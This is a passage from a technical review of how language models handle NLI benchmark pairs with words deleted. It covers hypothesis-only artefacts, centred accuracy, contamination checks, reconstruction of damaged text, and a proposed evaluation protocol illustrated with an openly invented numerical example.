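To check for reliance on cues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on MNLI's hypotheses alone and called a test pair "easy" if the classifier labelled it correctly. When nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on the others, OLMo 3 7B lost 4.0 less and Qwen lost 2.0 less. When only nouns and verbs remained, losses were larger on the easy pairs. Either lost cues or lost meaning could explain this reversal, as with the newly written items in the same study. The other five models showed no consistent effect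 on MNLI.

Putting corrupted examples in the prompt is a poor substitute for retraining the model as in corrupt-both, at least with five examples. OLMo 3 32B retained 0.72 on MNLI whether the five examples in its prompt were intact or had lost their nouns. RoBERTa's accuracy rose by about five points when its training pairs had lost their nouns as well as the test pairs.

### When a model gives nearly every pair the same answer

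Deleting words made some models favour one label. Muse Glimmer gave its most common answer to 63% of intact MNLI pairs and 96% of pairs with the nouns removed. Its accuracy dropped from 67.2% to 35.3%, a retained share of only 0.06, yet the table above lists its retained share as 0.47.

The difference comes from centring, a correction that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis applied wherever they had the model's score for each possible answer:

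centred score of an answer = its score for this pair − its average score over all pairs in the same condition

The model's prediction is then the answer with the highest centred score. Centring cancels out a constant preference for neutral and doesn't require the correct labels. For DeepSeek, it raised the retained share on MNLI from 0.22 to 0.49.

Both figures are worth reporting. Raw accuracy measures how often a user would get the right label, while centred accuracy measures how well the model's scores still distinguish the labels, even if one label nearly always wins. If a model answers neutral because the pair is meaningless, raw accuracy reflects that reasonable choice, but centring overrides it. Centring also assumes that the labels are about equally common, which is true of MNLI but not of every dataset.

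Mistral and Grok supplied no answer scores, so their retained shares are raw and may be too low by comparison.

### Contamination and familiar hypotheses

A benchmark contaminates a model's training data if its test items appear there. A model that has memorised a pair might still output its label from the words left after deletion, which would raise the retained share even if the dataset had no artefacts.

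Madaan and colleagues searched for eight-token sequences from NLI test items in the pretraining data of two models they had trained. Large parts of MNLI and SNLI overlapped with that data, but removing the overlapping items barely changed the scores. The researchers suspect that most matches came from premises, which are publicly available texts. Nearly every ANLI item overlapped, leaving too few others for a fair comparison.

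Talman and Chatzikyriakidis later searched the public pretraining text of OLMo 2 for 13-word sequences:

| Test set | Premises found | Long hypotheses found |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 21% | 18 of 448 |
| ANLI round 1 | 72% | 10 of 273 |
| ANLI round 2 | 71% | 5 of 218 |
| ANLI round 3 | 34% | 3 of 228 |

ANLI's first two rounds take their premises from Wikipedia, so finding a premise in a model's training data doesn't mean that the model has seen the pair or its label. ANLI's premises are also more familiar than MNLI's, but its retained shares are much lower, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce.

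They then compared the accuracy losses on pairs whose premises had been found with those on pairs whose premises had not, using four models, four test sets and five corruptions. Seven of the 80 differences were statistically significant, and they went in both directions. About four would be significant by chance, so the results offer little evidence that models lose less accuracy when the premise is familiar.

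These searches detect only exact copies, and the pretraining data of the other models is not public. Both searches also looked only for test items, so they would miss copies of MNLI's training set. A model could learn the dataset's artefacts from those copies even if it had never seen a test pair. The newly written items described earlier rule out memorised answers, but a model could still use cues learned from MNLI to answer them.

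A hypothesis can also be familiar because it states a known fact. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the relation in each premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis remained "George Bush is a politician from Texas". LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" if they had separately labelled the hypothesis true.

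*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this bias, which comes from pretraining, from the artefacts that a supervised model learns from a dataset. Either can let a model label a hypothesis without using the premise. The BioASQ results suggest that newer models still answer from stored knowledge when the evidence is missing.

McKenna and colleagues found that models used names to retrieve memorised facts. Without nouns, the Bush hypothesis becomes "is a from", which does not identify any fact. Accuracy could therefore fall sharply because the model can no longer retrieve the answer from memory, and the test would wrongly count that fall as evidence that the dataset requires inference.

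Hypothesis-only prompts can help detect this. Of the six models Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report in detail, five retained more accuracy on ANLI when given only the intact hypothesis than when given both sentences with the nouns removed. GPT-4o, for instance, retained 0.37 with no premise and 0.26 with no nouns. As with RoBERTa, some of the loss on ANLI must come from damage to the hypothesis itself, not from difficulty comparing it with the premise.

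### How much text can large models restore?

In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters within each word and asked models to restore the sentences. GPT-4 cut the number of letter edits separating the scrambled sentences from the originals by 95%. It also kept 87.8% of its question-answering performance when the evidence was scrambled. To exclude answers it already knew, the researchers subtracted the accuracy it reached when random letters replaced the evidence.

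Scrambled text is much easier to repair than a missing noun because all the letters are still there. *Language Re-generation* (2026) later tested a harder repair by asking models to recover sentences from altered word orders. Performance collapsed on longer sentences when the words were fully shuffled.

In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, Zou, Tong and Li (2026) deleted words from BBC news stories and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rebuild the text. They compared the rebuilt versions with the originals using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, and counted how many named entities were present.

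| Characters kept | BERTScore | Named entities present |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.98 | 94% |
| 50% | 0.93 | 72% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 27% |

Accuracy on names falls much more than overall similarity, even though the random deletions left some names in place. In one rebuilt story, "general election" became "general Kennedy". Removing every noun would remove all the names and most of the words that could help restore them, so a fluent reconstruction may be about a different subject.

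Work on shortening prompts to save money has a similar limitation. Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, removed common function words from 1,242 prompts to GPT-4o-mini, which cut 29.6% of the tokens. The new outputs had a BERTScore of 0.913 when compared with the originals. The most aggressive settings cut 40.3% of the tokens and lowered the score to 0.876. Scores this high may not mean much, because Zou and colleagues' texts scored 0.85 after losing nine tenths of their characters. That score came from a different version of the measure, so the comparison is rough. Chokshi also kept "not", "no" and "never" in the prompts, and still found commonsense reasoning prone to failure.

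*An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared six compression methods on 13 datasets and found that moderate compression improved results on a benchmark of long texts. An MNLI pair contains far less text that can be removed without loss. When only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were left, OLMo 3 32B retained 0.77 of its accuracy on MNLI and 0.26 on ANLI.

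Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, examined the internal activations of five models answering questions with words deleted or altered. A simple classifier could tell from the activations, almost without error, whether a prompt was damaged. The activations therefore contain the information needed to report a problem, even when a model answers without mentioning one. Predicting whether the answer would be wrong was harder, with an average AUC of 0.78.

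Garg and Beck count a damaged prompt as "repaired" if the model gets the answer right. Their repair rates therefore include lucky guesses and questions that never depended on the missing words, so they can't replace r in the formula above. An NLI study has to measure reconstruction separately.

### Artefacts in datasets written by language models

A new benchmark written by a language model avoids old test items but may add new artefacts. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. BERT scored between 86% and 96% on the model-written datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI.

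The researchers agreed with 94.3% of the labels they checked in GPT-4's dataset, slightly more than in SNLI, but GPT-4's hypotheses were repetitive. "Swimming" appears 16,281 times in the training hypotheses, and 92% of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions. These make up roughly a third of all contradictions in the training set. In SNLI, the most common word that points to contradiction at least 80% of the time is "sleeping", which appears in under 4% of contradictions.

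A classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored higher on GPT-4's dataset (88%) than on SNLI (72%), so GPT-4 had exaggerated some of the human annotators' habits. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found the same pattern in 2026 with a classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses, which scored 54.3% on MNLI and 65.5% on new items that language models had written in MNLI's style.

Better instructions can help, as the same classifier scored only 41.9% on the items whose instructions ruled out familiar cues. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) reports a hypothesis-only score of 59.5% for INLI, a dataset with model-written hypotheses, and 64.2% for MNLI. The two scores are not strictly comparable because INLI has separate labels for implicit and explicit entailment.

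A prompted model has no basis for connecting "swimming" with contradiction unless it has been exposed to the dataset or can detect the conflict with the premise. A low retained share from a prompted model therefore doesn't show that a model-written dataset is free of artefacts. Testing for them still requires training a hypothesis-only model.

### A protocol for prompted models

Nobody seems to have tested prompted models on noun-less NLI pairs with an "unanswerable" option, or compared their accuracy on pairs they can and cannot reconstruct. Both would take only a few extra prompts:

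1. Use recently written pairs if possible, and keep them private. For an older benchmark, search any public training data for the training pairs as well as the test pairs.
2. Ask for one of the three labels on the intact and corrupted versions of every pair, in separate conversations. Keep the instructions the same, and save the scores for each answer where the provider supplies them.
3. If the prompt includes examples, use the same ones throughout and include every label. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, found that the label of a single example noticeably changed the results for most of the small models they tested.
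4. Repeat both versions with "unanswerable" as a fourth option. Tell the model to use it when the words no longer make a statement, and to use neutral when both sentences make sense but neither label fits. The intact pairs will show how often the model rejects good sentences.
5. In a new conversation, show the corrupted pair and ask the model to restore both sentences. Don't mention labels, and don't let the model see its earlier answer.
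6. Have people compare the restored sentences with the originals without seeing any of the model's labels. Count a pair as reconstructable if the restored sentences preserve the meaning on which the label depends. The wording need not match exactly.
7. Set aside pairs where the model restores a rare name or number that nothing in the remaining words suggests. It may have memorised them.
8. Calculate the retained share separately for reconstructable and unreconstructable pairs. Also run a hypothesis-only prompt and a second wording of the instructions.

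To compare the four-option results with the others, give each "unanswerable" response the credit that a guess would earn:

adjusted accuracy = (correct labels + unanswerable responses / 3) / number of pairs

A model that rejects every pair then scores one third, the same as an even guesser.

#### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model labels 600 balanced pairs with and without nouns, choosing from the three labels. It can reconstruct 180 of them.

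| | Pairs | Correct when intact | Correct without nouns | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructable | 180 | 168 (93.3%) | 150 (83.3%) | 0.83 |
| Unreconstructable | 420 | 372 (88.6%) | 228 (54.3%) | 0.38 |
| All | 600 | 540 (90.0%) | 378 (63.0%) | 0.52 |

The overall share of 0.52 combines 0.83 for reconstructable pairs with 0.38 for the rest. Repair could explain much of the 0.83, although reconstructable pairs may also contain more helpful words. Repair is a poor explanation for the 0.38.

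With the fourth option now available, the model marks 240 of the 420 unreconstructable pairs as unanswerable and labels the other 180, getting 126 right. Counting rejections as errors gives 30% accuracy, which looks worse than guessing. The adjusted accuracy, which counts a third of the rejections as correct, is (126 + 80) / 420, or 49%.

If the model gave those 180 pairs the same labels in both runs, the remaining 102 correct answers in the three-label run came from pairs it later called unanswerable. Guessing would have produced about 80, with a standard error of 7.3. If the model knew k of the labels and guessed the rest,

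k + (240 − k)/3 = 102

so k = 33. For about 33 pairs, something in the remaining words pointed to the label even though the model could neither restore the sentences nor, by its own answer, make sense of them. Those are the pairs most likely to contain artefacts. The calculation doesn't identify them individually, but researchers could look for words that are unusually common among the 102 correct answers, then edit the premises as described earlier to see whether the model's labels change.
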